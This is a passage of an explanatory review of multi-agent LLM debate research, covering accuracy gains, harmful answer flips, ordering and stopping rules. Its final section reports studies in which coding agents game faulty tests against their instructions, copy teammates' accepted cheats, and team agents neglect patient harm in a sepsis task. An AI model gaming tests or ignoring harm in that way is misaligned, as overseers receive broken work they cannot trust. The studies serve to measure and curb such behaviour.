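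A randomly chosen model answered first, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, they exchanged up to two more messages. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek, so both finished above Qwen3's accuracy before debate. Each model's final figure probably covers the debates it opened, because the two failed to agree on only 148 questions, too few to explain the two-point gap between their final figures. On counterfactual questions, the hardest kind, Qwen3 gained 8.8 points and DeepSeek gained 12.1.

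When the models disagreed, they corrected each other far more often than they misled each other. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a first speaker that had been more than 90% confident in a wrong answer.

The yes-or-no format helps to explain this success. When two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so they only have to work out which, whereas on a multiple-choice question both can be wrong. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also close in strength. Vamosi and Forkert did not test how much either model would have gained from checking its own answer, so part of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than the debate.

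The transcripts also show how a correct answer can lose. 23% of DeepSeek's debate messages were 100 characters or fewer, sometimes just "yes" or "no", although its hidden reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's. Qwen3 had no access to that reasoning, so it could not affect Qwen3's answer.

### How much depends on the task and the instructions

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that many failures come from what the prompts ask debaters to do. They had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's responses under three sets of instructions. Competitive debaters defended opposite verdicts before a judge, and consensus-seeking debaters revised towards agreement. Collaborative debaters supplied missing evidence, accepted each other's correct points and looked for flaws in their own claims.

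The table uses the F2 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right and gives more weight to catching errors. When there was a judge, the first model in each pair also filled that role.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
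| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |

Competitive debaters invented evidence and overstated their case, and the judge missed many errors. Seeking consensus helped only the evenly matched pair, GPT-4o-mini and Llama. With a weaker partner, the stronger agent gave up correct judgements to reach agreement. Collaboration worked better than either competition or seeking consensus, but GPT-4o-mini still did worse with Mistral Small than alone.

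The instructions clearly matter, but the advantage of collaboration over consensus is smaller than the table suggests. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, it is 1.3 points on F2, which penalizes false alarms less than missed errors, but only 0.2 on F1, which weights the two equally. On the task of checking generated mathematics problems, this pair's F1 and F2 scores together imply that it caught every error but that only 64% of its alarms were right. The collaborative version also checked quotations automatically, so the change of goal was not the only difference.

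Chen, Niu and colleagues support their ranking with a proof that collaborative debate is at least as good as consensus-seeking debate, which is at least as good as competitive debate. Their definitions favour that order because they assume the worst possible stable outcome for competitive debate and the best possible one for the other two.

The task also matters. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), when a panel of agents and a single agent reached different verdicts on whether evidence supported a text, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third.

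Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested nine models on 13 datasets and found that debate improved reasoning more than knowledge. With Qwen2.5-14B, debate raised accuracy from 79.8% to 84.2% on competition mathematics but only from 76.4% to 77.4% on MMLU. A vote among five independent answers scored 82.8% and 76.2%, so most of the gain on mathematics came from having several attempts, and debate added just over a point to the vote on both.

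Some questions give agents little to argue about. In *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), debaters asked to reproduce famous quotations did not address one another's points, because an agent that has not memorised a quotation cannot work it out from another agent's reasoning.

### What failed debates look like

Li, Duan and colleagues read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by cause. In 65%, agents had reinforced each other's false assumptions, which the researchers call collective delusion. In another 17%, a correct answer appeared during the debate but was not chosen in the final selection step. In the remaining 18%, either correct agents gave in to a wrong consensus or the debate deteriorated through repetition or changes of format.

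The failure that Wynn and colleagues emphasise, in which a correct agent abandons its answer, therefore accounts for at most 18% of these cases. But the sample contains only wrong final answers, and many of them may have been wrong before the debate began, in which case a vote without debate would have failed too. The percentages therefore can't show how many failures debate caused.

Mixing models rarely helped in the same benchmark. On text questions, ordinary debate among different models averaged 72.9%, the same as the best group of identical models.

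Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, scored the discussion itself. The Virginia Tech team measured whether agents changed position with good reasons, whether they moved towards each other, how evenly influence was spread, and whether agreement came gradually. The last measure, called balance, starts from

1 − (largest fall in disagreement in one round / total fall).

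If 90% of the disagreement disappears in one round, this part of the score is only 0.1. The full score also includes a penalty for disagreement that keeps rising and falling.

On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, reaching consensus correlated only weakly with being right (0.17 to 0.20). The average of the process measures correlated more strongly (0.52 to 0.57). When the first majority was wrong, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores.

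There are two reasons to be cautious about that gap. First, a group with a wrong majority can recover only if agents change their answers, and two of the four measures reward changing answers. Second, another language model rated the quality of the reasoning, and it may have given higher ratings to reasoning that led to the right answer. The results support watching how a group reaches agreement, but they do not show that making a debate more gradual would make it more accurate.

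In political debates without a right answer, Pitre and colleagues found that mixed groups converged more gradually than groups of identical agents, with a balance of 0.20 against 0.12. The mixed groups' final positions were also less stable, and influence was slightly more concentrated in one agent.

### Harmful flips in stronger models

Frontier models and models that reason at length still make harmful flips, though usually less often than small models do. In ordinary debates, corrections often outnumber these flips.

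The largest count comes from *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), which reports 6,925 debates, each among three copies of the same model. Debate turned 253 correct majorities into wrong ones. Always keeping the result of the first vote would have prevented 251 of these collapses, but also 804 corrections. Six Qwen models lost an average of 25% of their correct majorities, compared with 2.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and averages of 1.5% for two OpenAI models and 0.3% for two Google models.

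Stronger models do not necessarily change their answers less often. Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised at almost the same rate, yet Llama lost correct majorities four times as often. A follow-up tested eleven reasoning models or settings, and all of them showed both collapses and corrections. Debate also ended with more correct answers than private revision did, whereas Bertalanič and Fortuna found the opposite for small models.

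When a model starts out accurate, even a low rate of harmful flips can cancel the benefit of debate. In one set of 200 questions, a GLM-4.6 group lost 6 of its 152 correct majorities and corrected 5 of its 48 wrong ones. Its recovery rate was 2.6 times its vulnerability rate, but at 76% initial accuracy it needed to be 3.2 times as high to break even, so accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

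Models that judge a debate without taking part show the same variation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash corrected 6 of its 198 judgements after reading arguments for both sides and changed none from right to wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of 196 but changed 11 from right to wrong.

Tests that stage a unanimous wrong group make models look easier to mislead than they are in ordinary debates. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous correct peers raised the rate of helpful changes from 32.7% to 51.5%. Those peers gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt its answer but not to show it how to solve the problem. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) compared staged peers with real ones on questions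 about images. All ten models yielded more to the staged group. With real peers, all ten corrected more of their errors than they did without peers, and five showed no detectable increase in abandoned correct answers.

Misleading evidence is harder to overcome when the whole group shares it. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Luna in a team with two weaker models and gave all three the same misleading sentence, chosen because it had already fooled Luna. After one round of debate, 55 of 232 initially correct teams were wrong, and only 11 of 232 initially wrong teams had recovered. The cases were selected to be difficult, so these rates do not describe everyday use, but they show that a strong member offers little protection against an error it is likely to make itself.

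## Rules for who sees what and when the debate stops

The designer of a debate may be unable to correct the errors the models start with, but can decide which messages each agent reads, in what order, and when the debate ends. These choices change how quickly the agents agree, but their effect on accuracy is less consistent. Some rules raise measured agreement partly by changing which answers are counted.

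### Silencing the lowest-ranked agent

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compared four sets of rules using the same models and prompts. In each of two rounds, three open models forecast how an event, such as the 2016 Fort McMurray wildfire, would affect US core inflation. Each set of rules had 100 matched runs, covering 20 events with five random seeds each.

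Under the within-round rule, agents spoke in turn and read what others had already written in the same round. Under the cross-round rule, they read only the previous round's messages. The ranked version added to the cross-round rule a judge that scored the first-round messages, tended to let higher-scoring agents speak earlier, and silenced the lowest-scoring agent. In a fourth condition, agents never read each other's messages.

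Convergence is the fall in the variance of the forecasts:

1 − (variance in the last round / variance in the first round)

with any negative result set to zero.

| | No interaction | Within-round | Cross-round | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.647 |
| Turns that took a stance on a peer | – | 32.0% | 28.2% | 25.6% |
| Difference in wording between agents | 0.717 | 0.663 | 0.640 | 0.639 |

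Convergence was 0.29 higher with the ranked version than with the cross-round rule. Neither of the other two debates converged detectably more than agents that had no contact.

Silencing an agent can produce part of that gain by itself. The formula gives a positive average even when agents ignore one another, because it scores any rise in disagreement as zero. If three agents drew fresh forecasts from the same bell curve in both rounds, average convergence would be 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, close to the 0.325 measured without interaction. Silencing one agent leaves two forecasts in the second round, and two random forecasts land close together more often than three do. The average then rises to 0.42, or to 0.46 if the software computes variance by dividing by the number of forecasts instead of one less. So between 0.11 and 0.16 of the 0.29 gain could come from dropping an agent at random.

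A judge that tends to silence the outlier would add more to measured convergence. If the forecasts are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and no agent changes its forecast, silencing the third agent still raises measured convergence from zero to above 0.97. Zargari Marandi did not test ranking without silencing, or silencing at random, so the share of convergence due to real persuasion is unknown. Comparing the same two agents in both rounds would have removed most of this problem.

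The main measures did not include forecast accuracy, so the ranked version may have converged on worse forecasts. The judge that chose which agents to silence had passed only a five-event test, in which it preferred relevant comments to obviously irrelevant ones, such as one about holiday photos.

### The answer listed last

The order of the answers can matter even when every agent sees all of them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten agents answer alone, read the others' solutions and revise once. All agents revised at the same time, so an agent's position mainly determined where its solution stood in the list that the others read. Nine models worked on logical deduction, geometric shapes and mathematics. These are the averages over the 27 combinations of model and task:

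| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 69.1% |
| Debate, usual order | 68.9% |
| Debate, best-supported answer last | 71.3% |
| Debate, correct answers last | 76.7% |

The bottom row measures how much position matters, but placing correct answers last can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key. The largest gain was 24.4 points, for a small DeepSeek reasoning model on geometric shapes.

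For practical use, Zhang and colleagues order the agents by how many others share their answer and put the most common answer last. The last position has the most influence, so this order helps when the majority is right but strengthens the shared error when the majority is wrong. With Qwen2.5-3B on logical deduction, the new order raised debate accuracy from 41.2% to 50.0%, but a vote without debate scored 54.0%.

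Being listed late helped wrong answers as well as right ones. On three selected questions, the researchers listed 40 solutions from one side, then added some from the other side at the end. About 20 additions were enough for a 50% change in the outcome, despite being outnumbered two to one. Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates listed the most confident peers first, so the same effect, if it held there, would have favoured the least confident ones.

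A fixed order and a random one gave similar accuracy, but the agents agreed more with the fixed order. With Qwen2.5-3B on geometric shapes, putting the correct answers first produced more agreement than either, without improving accuracy. Grouping similar answers together therefore seems to speed up agreement whether or not it makes the group more accurate.

### Independent drafts and hidden answers

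In the standard debates run by Kaesberg and colleagues, three Llama 3 8B agents had personas such as scientist or medical expert. One agent wrote a draft and the other two responded to it, often polishing it instead of proposing their own solutions.

The researchers tried several ways to keep answers more varied on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Having every agent write its own draft before reading anyone else's raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Replacing the conversation with only the solutions from the previous turn raised it by 7.4 points.

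Under a third restriction, agents shared their reasoning but not their final answers. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the final answers became more alike. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that a peer's reasoning influences an agent more than the answer alone does.

Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents a final solution and asked whether they would change it. Agents challenged the solution less often when they could also read the debate behind it, and on StrategyQA the challenge rate fell by 60%. More challenges would not necessarily have been better, because replacing the challenged solutions brought no general improvement and made about 3% of them worse on the two reasoning sets tested.

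### Voting against required consensus

The same study compared two ways of ending a debate. Under consensus rules, the debate ended as soon as enough agents said they agreed. Under voting rules, the agents talked for three turns and then voted, with another round of discussion after a tie. The table shows the average for each family of rules alongside the result for a single agent that reasons step by step.

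| | Single agent | Voting | Required consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The reading scores are F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and the other scores are accuracy in percent. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which let agents back as many solutions as they liked. They often backed all of them, and 59% of those debates produced no decision.

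Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and voting for reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2. The 13.2-point lead comes almost entirely from reading comprehension and murder mysteries, since the two methods tied on StrategyQA. The murder mystery results need particular caution because MuSR puzzles of this kind normally offer two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. If these did too, scores below 30% would suggest answers the software could not use more than poor reasoning, and the voting groups would be only slightly above chance.

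The reading result depends on whether the passage contains an answer. Consensus groups did better on SQuAD questions with no answer in the passage, especially under the strictest rule, while voting groups did better when there was an answer. A plausible reason is that groups required to agree settle on "no answer" more readily, which helps only when the passage has no answer.

Voting groups also talked longer before deciding, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the decision rule from that of the amount of discussion. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly overall as the number of rounds before the vote rose from one to ten, although it jumped at the tenth round. The study did not vary the number of rounds on the two tasks where voting had a large lead.

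### Agreement that has to last

A group that stops at its first agreement may stop too early. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three agents that answer 17, 17 and 13, where 13 is correct. After reading the others' reasoning, the first agent finds its mistake and changes its answer to 13. A majority vote returns 17 after the first round and 13 after the second.

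Their system, Aegean, borrows from the protocols that keep copies of a database identical across several computers. In those protocols, a value is permanent once a majority has accepted it. A majority among language models can disappear in the next round, so Aegean's standard setting requires an answer to have the support of two of the three agents for two consecutive rounds. In the example, 17 has a majority in round 1, which gives it a count of one. The majority switches to 13 in round 2, so the count restarts at one. If 13 still has two supporters in round 3, its count reaches two and the debate ends.

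On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 85% when the system accepted the first majority and about 98% when the majority had to last two rounds. Requiring three or four rounds brought no further gain. Time per problem rose steadily, from 4.8 seconds with one required round to 9.7 with four.

Aegean also saves time within a round. An ordinary debate waits for every agent before it continues, and some models take far longer than others. Ruan and colleagues measured the following with GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1:

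| | GSM8K | MMLU | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rounds to convergence | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Fastest model, seconds per round | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Slowest model, seconds per round | 15.2 | 45.0 | 370.6 |

No model was always the slowest, so removing one would not solve the problem. Aegean checks answers as they arrive and cancels the agents still running once enough answers agree.

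Aegean cut average latency by a factor of 1.2 to 20 compared with debates that waited for every agent and had a limit of four to six rounds. The twentyfold cut came on AIME, against the six-round limit and at the heaviest load, when delayed questions were queueing behind one another. With commercial models at a fixed load, latency fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.2. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the slower debates, at 97% against 98% on GSM8K, 60% for both on AIME, and 47% against 49.5% on olympiad problems.

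Cancelling slow agents can weaken the protection that the persistence rule provides. In the example, suppose the two mistaken agents finish first. Their two 17s are enough to end the round, so the third agent can be cancelled before they see its answer of 13. If the same two agents are faster again, 17 lasts for two rounds and becomes the final answer. The small losses in accuracy suggest this was uncommon on these benchmarks, but Ruan and colleagues do not report how often a cancelled agent would have been right. The risk should be greatest on questions that are easy to get wrong quickly and take a long time to solve correctly.

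### The assumption that agents match the best answer they see

Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean's output never gets worse from one round to the next. They assume that an agent that reads a set of solutions will produce one at least as good as the best in the set.

For a question with one right answer, this means an agent shown a correct solution always ends with the correct answer. The vulnerability rate would then be zero whenever an agent could still see its own correct answer, and the recovery rate would be 100% whenever at least one solution in the set was correct.

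To test the assumption, the researchers had a weak model and a strong one exchange their solutions:

| Accuracy before → after | GSM8K | MMLU | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% → 96% | 43% → 79% | 3% → 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% → 98% | 62% → 63% | 70% → 72% |

They take the results as support for the assumption, because the weak model improved greatly and the strong one did not get worse. But the assumption requires Llama to do at least as well after the exchange as DeepSeek-R1 did before it, and Llama fell short on two of the three sets. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 began with 63 correct answers in 90 attempts, and Llama ended with 49. So in at least 14 attempts, Llama received a correct solution and still gave a wrong answer.

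DeepSeek-R1's stability is also weak evidence that it can tell good reasoning from bad. It changed one answer in 100 on each of MMLU and GSM8K, and a model that changes so little would reject most valid corrections too. The test used only one pair of models, and their large difference in strength made the better solution unusually easy to identify.

Aegean's guarantee holds only if agents never adopt a worse answer, but that is the failure a debate most needs protection against. Debates among equals provide many counterexamples, including every correct majority that Li, Liu and Yuen saw turn into a wrong one. Aegean may still work well in practice, since its measured accuracy does not depend on the proof. The protocol also allows only for agents that stop responding, so it offers no guarantee against a hostile agent that keeps arguing for an error.

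### Stopping when the results settle

Hu and colleagues, whose theorem favours debate over a first vote, also designed a stopping rule for groups of seven judges. It works on a whole benchmark at once:

1. After each round, the software counts how many of the seven judges are right on each question.
2. It fits a curve to these counts. The curve is a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, so it can have one hump for questions that most judges get right and another for questions that most get wrong.
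3. It converts the fit into a cumulative curve, which gives the estimated share of questions at or below each level of accuracy.
4. It finds the largest vertical gap between this round's cumulative curve and the previous one, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
5. It stops when that gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

If 40% of questions had an accuracy below one half in the previous round and 43% do now, the gap at that accuracy is 0.03. The rule requires the gap to be below the threshold for two rounds because a single low gap can be temporary. With Gemini-2.0-Flash on a set of image questions, the gap fell below the threshold by round 3, rose again, and stayed below it only from round 6.

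Under the adaptive stopping rule, debates ended after two to eight rounds instead of the full ten, and accuracy fell by at most one point. Most of the reduction in rounds comes from using such a long debate as the baseline. In a separate check with Gemini, a fixed limit of three rounds scored within about 0.6 points of the adaptive rule on all six question sets. The adaptive rule took four to eight rounds to achieve that small gain.

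The larger limitation is that the rule needs labels showing which judges are right. It can therefore use labelled practice questions to choose a sensible number of rounds, but it can't detect whether a new debate has settled. It also doesn't favour good outcomes, since results on a benchmark can be stable even when many groups are unanimously wrong.

Morandi's rule can stop an individual debate without an answer key, because it uses a judge's score for how closely the agents agree. It applies a sequential test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which updates the odds between two hypotheses after each round and stops when the odds pass a threshold. If the user allows a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the group has agreed and a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it hasn't, the standard thresholds are 19 to 1 in either direction. Wald's guarantees, in their usual form, assume independent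 observations, but each round of a debate builds on the one before.

### Debating only uncertain answers

A system can save more by not starting a debate at all. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, one agent, the leader, first answers alone. The software then checks the probabilities the model assigned while writing its final answer. It counts the answer as uncertain if any part had a low probability or if the probability was spread over many alternatives.

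An uncertain leader first gets a challenge from one peer and revises. If it is still uncertain, a second peer offers support, and after that the system can call on an expert agent. The process ends as soon as the leader's answer passes the test. These are some of the results, with the average tokens per question in brackets:

| | One agent | Vote of seven | Debate of three | Selective debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
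| Gemini-2.0-Flash, mathematics | 80.0% (700) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, graduate-level science | – | 62.7% | 62.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, hardest mathematics | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |

The token savings are clear, but the source of the higher accuracy is less clear because none of the three baselines lets an uncertain agent reconsider alone. In earlier experiments, reconsidering alone accounted for much of debate's apparent benefit.

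The paper gives a lower bound for the gain in accuracy over the leader working alone:

gain ≥ (share of uncertain answers) × ρ × δ

where ρ is the chance that a consulted peer has the right reasoning, and δ is how much this raises the leader's chance of being right. If 20% of answers are uncertain, half the consulted peers are right, and a right peer adds 30 percentage points, the gain is at least three points. The bound assumes that a leader who meets no right peer is, on average, no worse off than before. Like Aegean's proof, it leaves out the harm that a persuasive wrong peer can do.

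The uncertainty test helps identify wrong answers but misses many of them. In a set of 2,000 mathematics answers, those whose least certain piece had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when it was below 0.50. About one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and a system that debates only uncertain answers passes these errors straight to the user. Debating answers with less uncertainty would catch more of the errors but require more debates.

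### Stability and truth

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) argues that the stopping rule of Hu and colleagues can detect agreement but not whether the agreed answer is correct. The objection also applies to Aegean, whose rule is satisfied whether three agents repeat 17 or 13 for two rounds. A rule based on agreement would also have accepted every error left at the end of Shu's experiment, because the agents were unanimous on all of them.

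Waiting longer does not solve this, because a group can become stable at any level of accuracy. A group is stable when its agents have almost stopped changing their answers, so both the vulnerability rate and the recovery rate are close to zero. An extra round helps only if some agent is still likely to detect the error, and agents that share a bias may never detect it.

A rule meant to indicate whether an answer is correct needs evidence from outside the debate. In *From Debate to Decision*, different models debate for a fixed number of rounds and state a probability for each possible answer. The system turns these probabilities into a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, then decides whether to act or pass the case on. The rate holds on average over many questions, so the set may contain the right answer less often for a particular kind of question.

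*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a system that estimates the reliability of each debate separately. After every round, the system finds earlier debates that were in a similar state and whose correct answers are known. It calculates how often those debates had the right answer and subtracts a margin for error. If 47 of the 50 most similar debates (94%) had the right answer and the margin is six points, the lower bound is 88%. A system that requires 90% would not yet act.

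This comes closer to measuring the risk of a wrong answer than counting quiet rounds does. The guarantee depends on similar-looking debates having similar chances of reaching the right answer. That might not hold for a new type of question on which every agent makes the same mistake, because the agents would agree as quickly and confidently as they did in the earlier debates that they got right.

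## Agent teams that check each other's work

Most of the debates in earlier sections end with an answer to a question. Agents also work in teams on longer tasks, such as writing software, where they build on each other's work and review it instead of debating. False beliefs can spread in such a team, as they can in a debate, and agents may also copy behavior from each other that their instructions forbid.

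### A cheat in the shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the second kind. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and predicted range of results. This makes it harder to pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

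Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were not allowed to get around the tests and had to report any task they could not complete as specified. An honest agent therefore either failed the faulty test or reported it.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, not from being in a team. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

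Once a teammate's accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These were live teams, in which nobody assigned agents to see a cheat, so part of the difference may come from problems on which cheating was easier. Another experiment planted the cheats, which allows a cleaner comparison:

| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
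|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Cheating carried over to new work within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

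Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. That gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because an agent that cheated early could have led its neighbours to cheat and then been counted as having cheating neighbours. About a third of the agents worked on a different problem, and none of them cheated, so a single cheater does not always start a spread.

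### Why rejection may not stop the spread

Rejecting a cheat is a form of critique, but it only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

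One likely reason is that the label gave a verdict without an explanation. In most of the experiments, software assigned the labels, and it also marked correct code "rejected" because that code failed the faulty test. An agent reading the record could not tell from the label whether a teammate had broken a rule or honestly failed.

The rejected code also stayed in the record, where other agents could learn from it. Vaid considers two explanations for the copying: agents may treat acceptance as permission to cheat, and they may learn how to cheat from the record. Agents copied identical code at different rates depending on its label, which supports the first explanation. An experiment with agents working alone supports the second. Showing them a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 to 12 of 60, and attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no further difference.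 If the second explanation is right, agents could learn to cheat even from rejected code. Deleting rejected cheats from the record would test this, but Vaid left that to future research.

Warnings that gave a reason worked better. When an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. But the warning had to come before the cheat was accepted. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, while 82% did after the same warning about a cheat that had already been accepted.

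Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, analysed what happens when agents read only work that has passed the tests. Suppose each agent reads k earlier submissions, and a small share x of the passing work consists of cheats. The chance of seeing one is about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent that sees one cheat produces a passing cheat itself, and u the chance that an agent that sees none passes honestly. The next batch of passing work then contains a share of cheats of about kxθ/u, so each step multiplies the share by

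R = kθ / u.

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, if agents solve 80% of the problems honestly, R is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If they solve only 30%, R is about 1.7 and cheating grows. Whether cheating spreads therefore depends on the difficulty of the work as well as the agents' willingness to cheat.

By the same reasoning, a reviewer that removed 90% of the cheats and half the honest solutions would reduce R to one fifth of its value (0.1/0.5). This holds only if rejected work is no longer visible, and in Vaid's record it stayed visible.

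In tests by Hu and colleagues, every reviewer reduced the number of cheats delivered, but even those that let almost none through also rejected genuine solutions. Most reviewers approved more cheats when they could see that the code had passed its tests, so an automatic pass can mislead the reviewer as well as the next coder. Similarly, *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct work. Asking them for their reasoning before their verdict improved their reviews most.

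Results for Claude and OpenAI models differ between the two studies of cheating. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, while in Vaid's experiments the OpenAI models cheated and the one Claude model did not.

### Wrong beliefs and broken rules

An agent that switches to a wrong answer in a debate may well believe it is right. Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions, and those that copied an accepted cheat often cited the acceptance as their reason. Correcting their beliefs about the task helped one model more than the other. When Vaid added a note above the cheat explaining that the test was wrong, the rate of copying fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1 agents, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna agents.

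How readily a model gives up a correct answer is also a poor predictor of how readily it will break a rule. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users pressure seven models, once over their answers to questions and once as customer-support agents allowed to change an account only for a verified user. Five of the models never broke the verification policy, including some that readily abandoned correct answers. The pressure came from users rather than other agents, but the result suggests that a model's vulnerability rate in a debate may not predict misconduct in a team.

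Shared errors are a danger in review as well as in debate. In *Refute-or-Promote (2026)*, which describes a method for finding software defects, more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that a nonexistent security flaw was real. Reviewers from a different model family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the same family had approved. Studies of review, like studies of debate, need a control without peers, since Vaid's 33% would otherwise have looked like an effect of teamwork.

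The protection a correct majority gives in a debate is less likely to carry over to agent teams. Team members submit their own work instead of voting, and passing the tests makes a cheat look like a working solution. One accepted example changed most of Vaid's gpt-4.1 agents, whereas one wrong peer reversed only about a tenth of correct answers on MMLU in the 23-model study described earlier. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

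### Safety problems that no agent owns

A team can also do harm without anyone copying a cheat, because each member leaves the problem to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

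No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating 27 of the 28 and nobody else would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. It shows which goal the agents favoured more than how well they programmed, because treating everyone would score 100%.

Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, scored 59 percentage points below a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task is weak evidence of a small gap on another.

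To look for a cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though nine agents had more opportunities than one. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

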